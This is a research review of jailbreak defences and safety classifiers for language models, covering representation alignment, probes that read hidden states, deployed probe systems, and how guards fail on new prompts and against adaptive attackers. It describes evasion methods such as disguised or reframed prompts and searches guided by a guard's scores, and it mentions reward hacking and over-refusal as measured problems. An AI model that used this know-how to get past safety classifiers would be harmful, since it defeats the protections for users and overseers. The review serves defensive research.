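Wu and colleagues write that SafeInt outperforms all the baselines, but the evidence for this comes from its results on Vicuna. Llama 2 resisted most of the attacks without any defence, and both SafeInt and ICD, a baseline that puts examples of refusals in the prompt, reduced the success rate of the rest to zero.

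ICD lowered Llama 2's score on MT-Bench, which tests how useful a model is on general questions, from 5.80 to 2.91 out of 10. With SafeInt the score was 5.82. Vicuna's score fell from 5.21 to 5.09 with SafeInt and to 4.84 with SafeDecoding. SafeInt also barely increased the time needed to generate each token. On OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, SafeInt lowered the success rates of four attacks from between 40% and 88% to at most 4%.

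Testing SafeInt on general questions can't show whether it makes a model refuse harmless requests that look harmful. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that simple classifiers of hidden states were accurate on ordinary and malicious prompts but inaccurate on harmless prompts that look harmful. SafeInt trains against such a classifier. Its training data contains no disguised harmless prompts, so it may move any disguised prompt towards refusal. Wu and colleagues could check this by applying their six disguises to harmless requests.

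The SafeInt paper repeated two of the automated searches against Vicuna with SafeInt in place, and at most 6% of the attacks succeeded. These searches were not designed around SafeInt, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found that a related defence, JBShield, failed against attacks that were designed around it.

### What each part contributes

The ablations used Vicuna and AdvBench.

| Version | Optimised suffix | Optimised prompt | PAIR | MT-Bench |
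|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 82% | 54% | 5.21 |
| Full SafeInt | 0% | 2% | 2% | 5.09 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 2% | 8% | 6% | 5.22 |
| Without the reconstruction loss | 2% | 12% | 8% | 4.09 |

The classifier and reconstruction losses provide most of the protection by themselves. Adding the contrastive loss stops one to three more attacks out of 50 and slightly lowers the MT-Bench score. Removing the reconstruction loss lowers that score by a point and weakens the defence. Wu and colleagues do not report results without the classifier loss, so it's unclear whether the contrastive loss could replace it.

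The SafeInt paper also varied the intervention layer from 10 to 20. Middle layers generally worked better than later ones, and layer 13 worked best. Starting alignment after layer 15 weakened the defence, but not drastically.

### Later work on aligning the protected model

Activation consistency training builds a similar alignment into the model's weights. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models so that their hidden states for a disguised prompt would match, at every layer, those the original model computed for the plain version. Unlike SafeInt, this method pairs each disguised request with its own plain version.

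A preliminary experiment supports aligning many layers. Irpan and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and the model avoided agreeing 49% of the time. Replacing the hidden states at every layer with those from the same question without the suggestion raised this to 86%, but replacing them at a single layer raised it only to 65%.

However, aligning the states (activation training) worked less well against disguised harmful requests than training the model to repeat its plain-prompt response (response training). With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.1% of attacks still succeeded after activation training, compared with 5.7% after response training. The model stayed more useful after activation training, answering 88.3% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 75.5% after response training.

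In a later study of five reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) found activation training more reliable than response training. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* describes how they used about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests per model, along with harmless prompts on which they trained the model to keep its internal states unchanged. After activation training, fixed attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of the five models. The researchers also trained an attacking model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded almost every time against undefended models, but almost never against three of the models with activation training. Activation training lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by a few points, and the study did not test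 attackers with access to the model's gradients.

They also found that the defence amounts largely to one direction in the model's hidden states. Adding a large multiple of that direction to the hidden states of the undefended Qwen3-8B made it refuse nearly all disguised harmful requests, though it also refused about 21% of harmless prompts. This is consistent with SafeInt's success using only four directions.

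Linear corrections also have theoretical limits. According to *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, an intervention can remove harmful concepts without damaging harmless ones if the model encodes them linearly, but not in general. The paper proposes training the model to identify any unsafe concept before it responds, which makes harmful and harmless concepts easier to separate. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, apply a contrastive loss to the hidden states of reasoning models and combine it with reinforcement learning. They report that the safety of final responses improved by an average of 89.6% over the original models.

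All these methods depend on how the model treats the plain request. Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model refused the plain request, because training on the others could make the model consistently unsafe. In Africa and Mani's experiments on misbehaving models, activation consistency training reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs but raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points.

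### Aligning a separate guard with the protected model

The construction that follows extends the idea to a separate guard. The developer runs the guard and the protected model on the same request, keeps the protected model fixed, and trains the guard to minimise

$$L(f_\theta(x'), y) + \lambda \sum_{\ell \in S} \big\lVert P_\ell\, h^{G}_{\ell}(x') - h^{M}_{m(\ell)}(x^{*}) \big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the altered text $x'$ with its safety label $y$. In the second, $h^G_\ell$ is the guard's hidden state at layer $\ell$, $h^M_{m(\ell)}$ is the protected model's state at the matching layer $m(\ell)$, and $P_\ell$ is a projection matrix. The text $x^*$ is either the altered text or its plain version. After training, the guard runs without the protected model, whereas classifiers such as SIREN and Sentinel use that model's states each time they classify a text.

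The closest published methods use teachers or training targets other than the protected model's representations. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) aligns a guard's hidden states with those of a teacher that is itself a safety classifier and writes out its reasoning. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) trains small guards on the verdicts of Llama Guard 3. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) describes a detector that uses a contrastive loss to separate harmful from harmless prompts, without using any protected model's states.

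### Matching layers and widths

The simplest way to match layers is by relative depth. If the guard has 24 layers and the protected model has 32, the guard's layer 12 matches the model's layer 16. This is only a starting point, because the most informative depth varies between models and tasks.

If the guard's states have 1,024 numbers and the protected model's have 4,096, $P_\ell$ is a matrix of about 4.2 million numbers that converts the guard's states to the protected model's width. The developer trains it with the guard and discards it afterwards. The protected model's side should have no trainable matrix, because if trainable matrices projected both sides to a common width, training could reduce the distance to zero by setting both matrices to zero.

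Even the best possible projection from 1,024 numbers can't reproduce every state of 4,096 numbers. Much of each state also holds information irrelevant to safety, such as how to phrase the answer, and a small guard would waste capacity copying it. The developer could instead measure the distance only along a few directions that separate harmful from harmless requests. The match is also only as reliable as the learned projection, a risk that *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) points out for an earlier method of training one language model on another.

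Relative representations avoid the projection. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each state by its angles to the states of a fixed set of anchor texts. With 600 anchors, the description has 600 numbers, whatever the model's width. They also join the states from all layers before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match layers. A guard could learn to reproduce the protected model's angles.

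Their results suggest that different models organise safety information similarly enough for this to be feasible. They trained probes on one model to predict Llama Guard 3's verdicts on its responses, then applied the probes unchanged to other models. On BeaverTails, the AUROC was 94.9% on the original model and 86.4% after transfer, with a standard error of 4.6 points. On ToxicChat, it fell from 87.5% to 83.6%. Transfer sometimes failed even when the new model's states clearly contained the information. They did not test the probes on altered text or train a guard.

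A guard built from the protected model needs no projection. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the two have the same layers, widths and tokeniser.

### Matching tokens

If the guard and the protected model use different tokenisers, the fifth token of the guard's input may cover different text from the fifth token of the protected model's. Research on distillation, in which one model learns from another's output probabilities, offers several solutions. *CSD* (2026) uses character positions to pair groups of tokens that cover the same text. *SimpleOPD* (2026) pairs single tokens that cover exactly the same characters and leaves the rest unmatched.

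A natural way to compare hidden states is to pair tokens that end at the same character, since each state can draw on all the text up to that point. If one tokeniser splits "orchard" into "orch" and "ard" and the other into "or" and "chard", the developer would compare only the states at the final "d". This rule would leave the most tokens unmatched in misspelled words, where alignment would help the guard most.

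*TokAlign* (2025) instead adapts one model to another's vocabulary, which makes token-by-token training possible but requires changing the guard before safety training. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* avoids hidden states and classifies a request from the probabilities that the protected model gives to 500 selected words as the first word of its answer. A guard could learn to predict those probabilities.

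When the target comes from the plain text, token positions don't correspond even with a shared tokeniser, because the two texts contain different words. Irpan and colleagues found that matching all positions made training unstable, so they used only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, there were about six such tokens, mainly the markers between the user's message and the answer. A guard and a protected model may use different markers, but the developer could append the same short text to both inputs, as David and colleagues did for their probe, and compare the states at the end of that text.

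### Two possible targets

If the target is the protected model's state on the altered text ($x^* = x'$), the guard learns to represent that text as the protected model does. The developer doesn't need a plain version of the text, and so can use even unlabelled user prompts as examples for the distance term.

The guard would also copy the model's misinterpretations. That may be acceptable while it protects only that model, because a model that misinterprets a harmful request is less likely to answer it usefully. The guard could become unsafe after an upgrade to a model that interprets requests more accurately. If, as SafeInt assumes, a disguise moves the protected model's state away from its states for plain harmful requests, the guard learns that displacement too, and the safety labels then have to train it to classify the displaced state as harmful.

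If the target is the state on the plain text ($x^* = x$), the guard learns to ignore the alteration. This could work even where the protected model misreads the altered text, but it requires reliable pairs of texts with the same meaning. Matching the target may also be impossible in some cases, such as when missing diacritics have made two Polish words identical. The pairs should include harmless texts, so that the guard learns to give an altered harmless request the state of a plain harmless one. SafeInt's training has no equivalent of these harmless pairs.

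For ordinary typing errors, the two targets may be almost the same, because the disturbance that David and colleagues measured fades quickly. The targets should differ most for heavily disguised requests.

A guard can also learn to ignore alterations without a protected model, by matching its states on altered text to its own states on plain text. A fair test would train four guards on the same altered examples: one with labels alone, one aligned with its own plain-text states, and two aligned with the protected model's states, one for each target. If the guard aligned with its own states had the same evasion rate and false positive rate on altered harmless text as the others, the protected model's states would add nothing.

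## SIREN and Sentinel: classifiers that read the protected model's layers

A small classifier can read the protected model's hidden states directly, so a developer doesn't have to train a guard to imitate them. The protected model already computes these states when it processes a prompt, so the classifier adds almost no computation. SIREN and Sentinel both work this way, using states from several layers. They outscored dedicated guards in their developers' tests, but those tests did not cover misspelled text or general paraphrases. Sentinel also flagged nearly all the harmless texts in one of its test sets.

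### SIREN: neurons from every layer

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built SIREN on general-purpose language models whose weights stay fixed. At each layer $l$, SIREN averages the model's internal values over all the tokens of a text into one vector, $\bar x_l$. A linear probe learns to separate harmful from safe texts using that vector. The probe's loss includes an L1 penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes most of them towards zero.

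SIREN ranks the individual numbers in $\bar x_l$, which the researchers call neurons, by the size of their probe weights. It keeps the smallest set, $S_l$, that accounts for a chosen share of the total weight. In Llama-3.2-1B, reaching 60% required 571 of 32,706 neurons, and reaching 90% required 4,214.

The next step weights each layer by its probe's F1 on validation data, $f_l$, and joins the selected neurons into one long vector:

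$$\alpha_l = \frac{f_l - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}, \qquad z = \big[\alpha_1 \bar x_{1,S_1},\; \dots,\; \alpha_L \bar x_{L,S_L}\big]$$

SIREN gives the layer with the best probe score a weight of 1, the layer with the worst a weight of 0, and scales the others in between. If the scores run from 0.60 to 0.80, a layer that scores 0.75 is three-quarters of the way up that range, so its weight is 0.75. Giving every layer the same weight lowered average F1 by 1.3 points in the two models tested. A small neural network with two or three hidden layers then classifies $z$. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN has about 14 million trainable parameters, and training took six hours on one GPU.

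### What the comparison with guards measures

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guards fine-tuned from the same underlying models. The table gives macro F1, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Underlying model | Guard | Guard's F1 | SIREN's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama Guard 3 1B | 70.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 83.4 | 86.7 |
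| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | 77.0 | 86.3 |

SIREN had an advantage because it trained on 236,528 examples from the training portions of these seven benchmarks, so it could learn how each one labels borderline texts. More than half of its gain over Qwen3Guard came from one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation. Both sizes of Qwen3Guard scored higher than SIREN on ToxicChat and WildGuard's test set.

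Another result suggests that the training data and the final classifier matter more than the choice of model. Applying SIREN to the hidden states of Llama Guard 3 8B raised F1 from 77.0 to 87.1, slightly above the 86.3 that SIREN reached on the general-purpose Llama. The guard's layers evidently contained information that its output did not use. Fine-tuning Llama Guard on SIREN's 236,528 examples would show how much of the gain comes from the data alone.

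Think, a set of reasoning traces that SIREN had not trained on, was a better test of generalisation. On the 8-billion-parameter model, SIREN beat the guard by an average of 11.2 points. While the text was still being generated, SIREN also caught more harmful traces than a specialised version of Qwen3Guard, but that test did not measure false alarms.

Jiao and colleagues estimate that a guard needs about four times as much computation as SIREN, because the guard writes four tokens while SIREN needs one pass through the model. Their formula leaves out most of the computation needed to read the 128-token prompt, an amount that is the same for both. If the formula included it, a separate guard would need only about 2% more computation than SIREN running on a separate model of the same size. SIREN saves a large amount of computation by reusing the states of a protected model that has to read the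 prompt anyway.

### Sentinel: a few complementary layers

Sentinel reads only the last token's hidden state, which can draw on the whole prompt. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) first trains a small probe at every layer and keeps the layers whose probes separate harmful from harmless prompts well. It then reframes harmful prompts, for instance by presenting them as fiction, adding a role or shifting the topic, and records how each layer's probe scores each kind of reframing.

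These scores form a profile for each layer. The selection program starts with the most accurate layer and adds another only if its profile differs enough from those already chosen. The final classifier, a network with 100 hidden units, takes the joined states of the selected layers as input. For Llama-3.1-8B, the program chose 5 of the 32 layers (1, 6, 9, 11 and 20). With 4,096 numbers per layer, the classifier has about 2 million parameters, and all versions have fewer than 5 million.

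The aim is for some layers to catch what others miss. In Llama-3.1-8B, a framing phrase placed before the prompt left detection high in the early layers but sharply reduced it in the deeper ones. A phrase placed after the prompt mainly disrupted the middle layers. Liu, He and colleagues also report that such reframing reduced the models' refusals by 41% but the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. This supports the premise that a model's hidden states can still reveal harm when the model no longer refuses.

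SIREN works well when it averages over tokens, but averaging reduced Sentinel's accuracy from over 90% to 33% on one test set. SIREN was trained on a far wider range of texts, which may explain the difference.

### Sentinel's detection and false alarms

Sentinel's narrow training set held 1,000 short captions of sexually explicit images and 1,000 short, harmless descriptions of home life. The table compares the Sentinel version for Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Guard 3 8B and a classifier for sexual text. The first three test sets contain prompts for image generators, and "Labelled" combines tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text. The last row is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

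| Texts flagged | Sentinel | Sexual-text classifier | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, harmful (sensitive words replaced) | 93% | 87% | 57% |
| I2P, harmful (real prompts) | 93% | 53% | 36% |
| MMA, harmful (modified to pass filters) | 92% | 95% | 49% |
| Labelled, harmful | 99% | 96% | 28% |
| Labelled, harmless | about 95% | about 84% | about 6% |

Sentinel's accuracy on Labelled was 84%, which a classifier that flagged everything would also have achieved, because 84% of the texts in that set are harmful. Across six protected models, Sentinel flagged between 91% and nearly 100% of the harmless texts. With a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless texts, it would have caught 5% to 26% of the harmful ones.

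The training data may explain this, because a classifier that has seen only cosy domestic scenes as harmless examples can learn to treat anything else as harmful. Such a classifier would also do well on the researchers' collection of jailbreaks. Sentinel scored 91% on that collection, while three other methods that read a model's internals scored between 67% and 72%. However, Sentinel distinguished harmful from harmless multi-turn conversations with 97% accuracy, so it doesn't flag every unfamiliar text.

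The paper's main claim is that Sentinel keeps its detection accuracy above 94% under attack while the baselines drop by 32%, but its tables only partly support this. Accuracy on the three sets of image prompts ranged from 88% to almost 100%, depending on the protected model. No table compares the baselines on the same prompts before and after an attack, so the source of the 32% is unclear. In a separate test, an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of Sentinel evaded it up to 58% of the time.

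SneakyPrompt and MMA are the closest of these tests to the alterations that ordinary guards miss, since both change a prompt's wording. The framing phrases and the jailbreak collection cover attacks on chat models more generally. Liu, He and colleagues do not report separate results for typing errors, look-alike letters or faithful paraphrases.

### What several layers add to one

The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator allows a cleaner comparison of one layer with several. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) compute two prototypes at each layer, the average state for safe prompts and the average state for harmful ones. They classify a new prompt by its distance to the two prototypes, adjusted for how widely the states vary in each direction, and combine the results from a small set of layers.

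Using several layers instead of only the last one raised average F1 by 0.6 to 3.4 points in four models. Replacing ordinary distance with the adjusted distance had a larger effect, adding 5.8 to 10.4 points with only the last layer. The best version scored 90.2, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard. The method flagged about 1% of prompts in datasets containing only harmless prompts.

*HERALD* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measures how closely the last token's state aligns with a learned "harm direction" at each layer. This value tended to rise through the layers for harmful prompts and stay near zero for harmless ones. A network with 288 parameters classifies the prompt from seven features of this curve, such as its final height and the layer at which it first becomes large.

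HERALD's average F1 was 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than that of the best single layer, even though the researchers chose that layer after seeing the results. They credit the layer where the rise starts with the largest gain of any feature, but adding it to the other six raised average F1 by only 0.2 points. HERALD also lost accuracy when harmless text followed a prompt. F1 fell from 86.3 to 81.5 with the longest addition tested.

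Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested more directly whether the shape of the curve matters, using nine models and seven benchmarks. At each layer, their probe measures how far a prompt lies on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary. Features describing this position gave an AUROC of 0.954, and adding features for the change between layers raised it only to 0.955. Whether a prompt stays on the unsafe side through many layers therefore matters more than how it moves between them.

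At a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, using several layers instead of the best single layer raised detection from 68.6% to 75.0%. The gain in AUROC looks small, since the best single layer already reached 0.941. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino et al., 2026) found that a direction at a single layer separates safe from unsafe text. The two findings are compatible, since one layer can provide most of the signal while others help with difficult cases.

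### When the dataset changes

Sim and Park also trained their probes on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh. The average AUROC fell to 0.898 for Geometry-Lite and 0.842 for the best single layer. The hardest benchmarks were BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF. When one of these was left out of training, Geometry-Lite's average AUROC on it was 0.821, and it caught only 29% of harmful prompts at a 5% false positive rate. Part of this weakness comes from the benchmarks themselves, because AUROC on the three was only 0.883 even when the probe had trained on them.

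SIREN was trained on all three datasets, so its scores on them probably overstate how well it would handle unfamiliar text. Text from a developer's users may differ from the training data even more than one benchmark differs from another.

The simplest version of Geometry-Lite did best on the three hard benchmarks, catching 37.5% of harmful prompts at the same false positive rate. It compares a prompt's distance to the average safe state and the average unsafe state at each layer, without fitting a boundary. Sim and Park also measured how far apart safe and unsafe prompts lay relative to the spread within each group. On the hard benchmarks, fitted linear boundaries kept only 31% of the separation they had on their training data, while distances to the averages kept about 95%. Those distances had separated the training data less sharply, so a developer may have to accept lower scores on familiar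 data to get better ones on new data.

These tests used different sets of prompts rather than altered versions of the same prompts, so they don't measure evasion rates. They show that a probe can lose much of its accuracy even without an attacker, because a new set of prompts covers different harms in a different style.

### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic uses a probe to reduce the computation needed to screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads the protected model's internal states as the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reviews the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

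The probe must judge an answer before it is complete, but each training label applies to the whole exchange. Penalising the probe equally at every token would teach it to suspect the harmless opening of an answer that turns harmful later. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's logits over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$ at position $t$, and weight the loss at each position:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, L\big(\sigma(\bar z_t), y\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{s} \exp(\bar z_{s})}$$

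Here $\sigma$ converts a logit into a probability. If an answer has two positions with averaged logits of −3 and 3, the second receives 99.8% of the weight. The probe is therefore barely penalized for scoring the opening of a harmful answer as harmless, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

The table compares the full system with earlier versions. Computation is relative to the previous generation of classifiers.

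| System | Relative computation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe system uses about one fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier and one eighth as much as the two-stage system without a probe. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% to the second stage. The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate on harmless traffic should be at most about 0.05%. The other two systems had slightly lower refusal rates.

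The number of layers mattered here too. On a fixed collection of about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, a probe that read every layer let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) test several designs that read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their preferred probe gives each token a score and an importance weight, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. The table compares it with a simple linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a guard.

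| Test prompts | Preferred probe | Simple probe | Prompted Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding, flagged | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Very long ordinary prompts, flagged | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Plain harmful requests, missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts, missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Harmful requests with known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
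| Harmful requests retold as narratives, missed | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed almost every harmful request in very long prompts because averaging over all tokens diluted the few relevant ones. SIREN also averages over all tokens, so it could have the same weakness, but its evaluation did not include prompts this long.

The narratives come closest to testing paraphrase. The researchers kept only those that drew a harmful response from the protected model, so the model had understood each request. The preferred probe still missed 42.5% of them, five times its miss rate on plain requests. A classifier with access to the protected model's states can therefore still miss a harmful request that the model has understood.

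The preferred probe missed fewer harmful requests when they included known jailbreaks than when they were plain, which is surprising if it classifies only the request itself. It may treat signs of a jailbreak as evidence of harm, and Gamma-Guard may do the same.

Running the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as running the prompted models. In a combined system, the probe decides the clear cases and a prompted model decides the uncertain ones. One such system, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower overall error than the prompted model alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The false positive rates in the table come from test sets, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's refusal rate on real traffic. If the preferred probe worked alone and flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, it would raise about 7,000 false alarms per million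 of them, which is one reason to add a second check.

### Access, retraining and shared errors

All these classifiers need the protected model's internal states. A company that uses a model through a remote service usually can't obtain them, so the provider would have to run the classifier. The company could instead run SIREN on a separate open model, but it would pay for an extra model and lose the benefit of sharing the protected model's representation. SIREN's benchmark tests resemble this arrangement, because the underlying models processed existing texts and did not have to answer the prompts.

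A classifier also depends on the model whose states it was trained on. After an upgrade, the same numbers may represent something else, and layers may differ in number or width, which is also a problem when aligning a separate guard. The classifier may then need retraining, which is quick. For a model with 72 billion parameters, extracting the states and training Sentinel's classifier took about 19 minutes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that their method was competitive when trained on only 1,000 examples. Setting a new threshold and checking false alarms on representative traffic is likely to take longer.

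Errors that the classifier shares with the protected model are harder to fix. The most dangerous case is a harmful request that the model answers because its internal states represent the request as harmless. A classifier that reads the same states may also misclassify the request.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. They measured how often four models gave harmful responses to harmful prompts from WildGuard's test set, with and without their classifier.

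| Protected model | Harmful responses, no classifier | With classifier | Share of harmful responses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.5% | 18.3% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.2% | 15.5% | 57% |
| OLMo2 7B | 20.8% | 14.6% | 30% |

The classifier's F1 with OLMo2 was 88.5 on this benchmark, so it must have caught at least 79% of the harmful prompts. Yet it prevented only 30% of the harmful responses, because most of the prompts it caught were ones OLMo2 would have refused anyway, and it often missed those OLMo2 answered. It may have missed them because it shares OLMo2's representations, or because they are hard for any guard to recognise. Running a separate guard on the same prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

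A separate classifier can compensate for some of a probe's errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with the separate classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers.

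## Unseen alterations, adaptive attackers and later fine-tuning

A guard that does well in its developers' tests can still fail on unfamiliar text, against an attacker who searches for its weaknesses, or after a developer fine-tunes it for a new purpose. A mathematical proof could in principle rule out some of these failures, but existing proofs cover only a small part of what a user can write.

### New prompts or harder prompts

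In November 2025, Young tested ten public guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. About half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as academic research or company business. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard overall, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

Some guards' accuracy falls partly because only 7% of the new prompts are harmless, compared with about 38% of the public ones. A guard that passes nearly everything will score lower on the new set even if it is no worse at recognising harm. The last two columns of the table use the published totals to estimate the share of harmful prompts each guard caught. They give ranges because Young does not report separate results for the ten harmless new prompts.

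| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. The share Qwen3Guard caught fell by about as much as its accuracy did.

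Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the guards' training data (contamination), but says the study can't prove it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million training samples, some labelled by people and some synthetic, but this doesn't settle whether the prompts were among them. Many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so a guard could also have learned their style from similar texts without seeing the test prompts themselves.

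The new prompts also seem to be harder. Across all the guards, the error rate was 97% on requests framed as company business and 77% on those framed as research, compared with 9% to 28% on the JailbreakBench categories. The harmful purpose is explicit in the JailbreakBench requests, but many of the new ones could come from someone with a legitimate reason to ask.

Some labels are also debatable. Young's examples include a customer's plea for a late refund after a bereavement and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. The study appears to count prompts in the chemical question's category as harmful. A guard that passes these examples may be following its own policy correctly. According to Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, safety datasets define harm inconsistently, and a single guard struggles to learn all the decision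 boundaries that different threats need.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for such cases, and Young does not explain how the study counted it. In the Qwen team's tests, treating controversial prompts as safe instead of unsafe lowered the 8B guard's F1 on one benchmark from 91.4 to 76.0.

The way Young ran the guards may also have affected the results. In the Qwen team's tests, Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 99.0 on HarmBench, which means it caught about 98% of those harmful prompts. In Young's study, it caught about 22% of the public harmful prompts. Most of Young's prompts were jailbreaks, which are harder to catch than plain requests, but the instructions given to the guard or the rules for reading its output could explain part of the difference.

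Young recommends choosing guards by how little their accuracy falls on new prompts, but a small drop is of little value if the guard was inaccurate to begin with. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points, yet it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and correctly passed only 66% of the harmless ones. In 11% of cases it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it.

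A better way to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty is to keep the test texts fixed and change the training data. Fomin (2026) did this for probes in *When Benchmarks Lie*, and AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower when the training data excluded the whole dataset that the test texts came from. Contamination could be tested similarly, by training one copy of a guard with the public prompts and another without them.

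Further training can repair a failure once someone notices it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard in commercial use that scored 21.56 out of 100 on a new category, misinformation about territorial sovereignty. After retraining, it scored 98.98. It also scored between 92 and 97 on three published jailbreak methods absent from its training.

AdaptiveGuard, another system in the same comparison, learns from inputs that look unusual. It scored only 18.80 on the sovereignty texts because they looked ordinary and never triggered its learning. Unusual wording is thus an unreliable sign that a guard needs new data, so developers also need to check samples of ordinary-looking traffic.

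### Why a list of attacks is not a worst case

A fixed test can find weaknesses but can't establish how bad the worst one is. Let $A(x)$ be all permitted alterations of a harmful text $x$, and let $T(x)$ be the few that a test includes. If $m(x')$ is 1 when the guard misses the altered text $x'$ and 0 when it catches it, then

$$\max_{x' \in T(x)} m(x') \;\le\; \max_{x' \in A(x)} m(x')$$

Adding alterations to the test can never lower the left side. The evasion rate on a list is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with access to all of $A(x)$ could achieve on the same texts.

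Random sampling allows a stronger conclusion, but only about random alterations. If a guard catches all of 300 randomly chosen alterations, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of alterations drawn in the same way. But an attacker needs only one success, and if each alteration had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

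Real attackers also learn from failed attempts. If they can see the guard's numerical score, they can tell whether their last change made the text look safer to the guard and use that to improve the next attempt. Kanwat (2026) reports in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* that training cut evasion on held-out attack families from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, but a search guided by the guard's score still evaded it on 47 of 50 items. Fomin notes that Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks in 2025 to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

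Researchers should run the search for attacks on the finished guard instead of reusing attacks that worked on an earlier version. They should report how many attempts the search made, whether it had access to the guard's scores or only its verdicts, and how success rose with the number of attempts. Even then, a failed search does not rule out attacks that a different search might find.

A developer can make an attacker's search harder without changing the guard. Returning only a verdict gives the attacker less information than returning a score, although anyone can compute the scores if the guard's weights are public. The developer can also limit repeated attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and about 95% in 300 attempts.

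### Fine-tuning on harmless data

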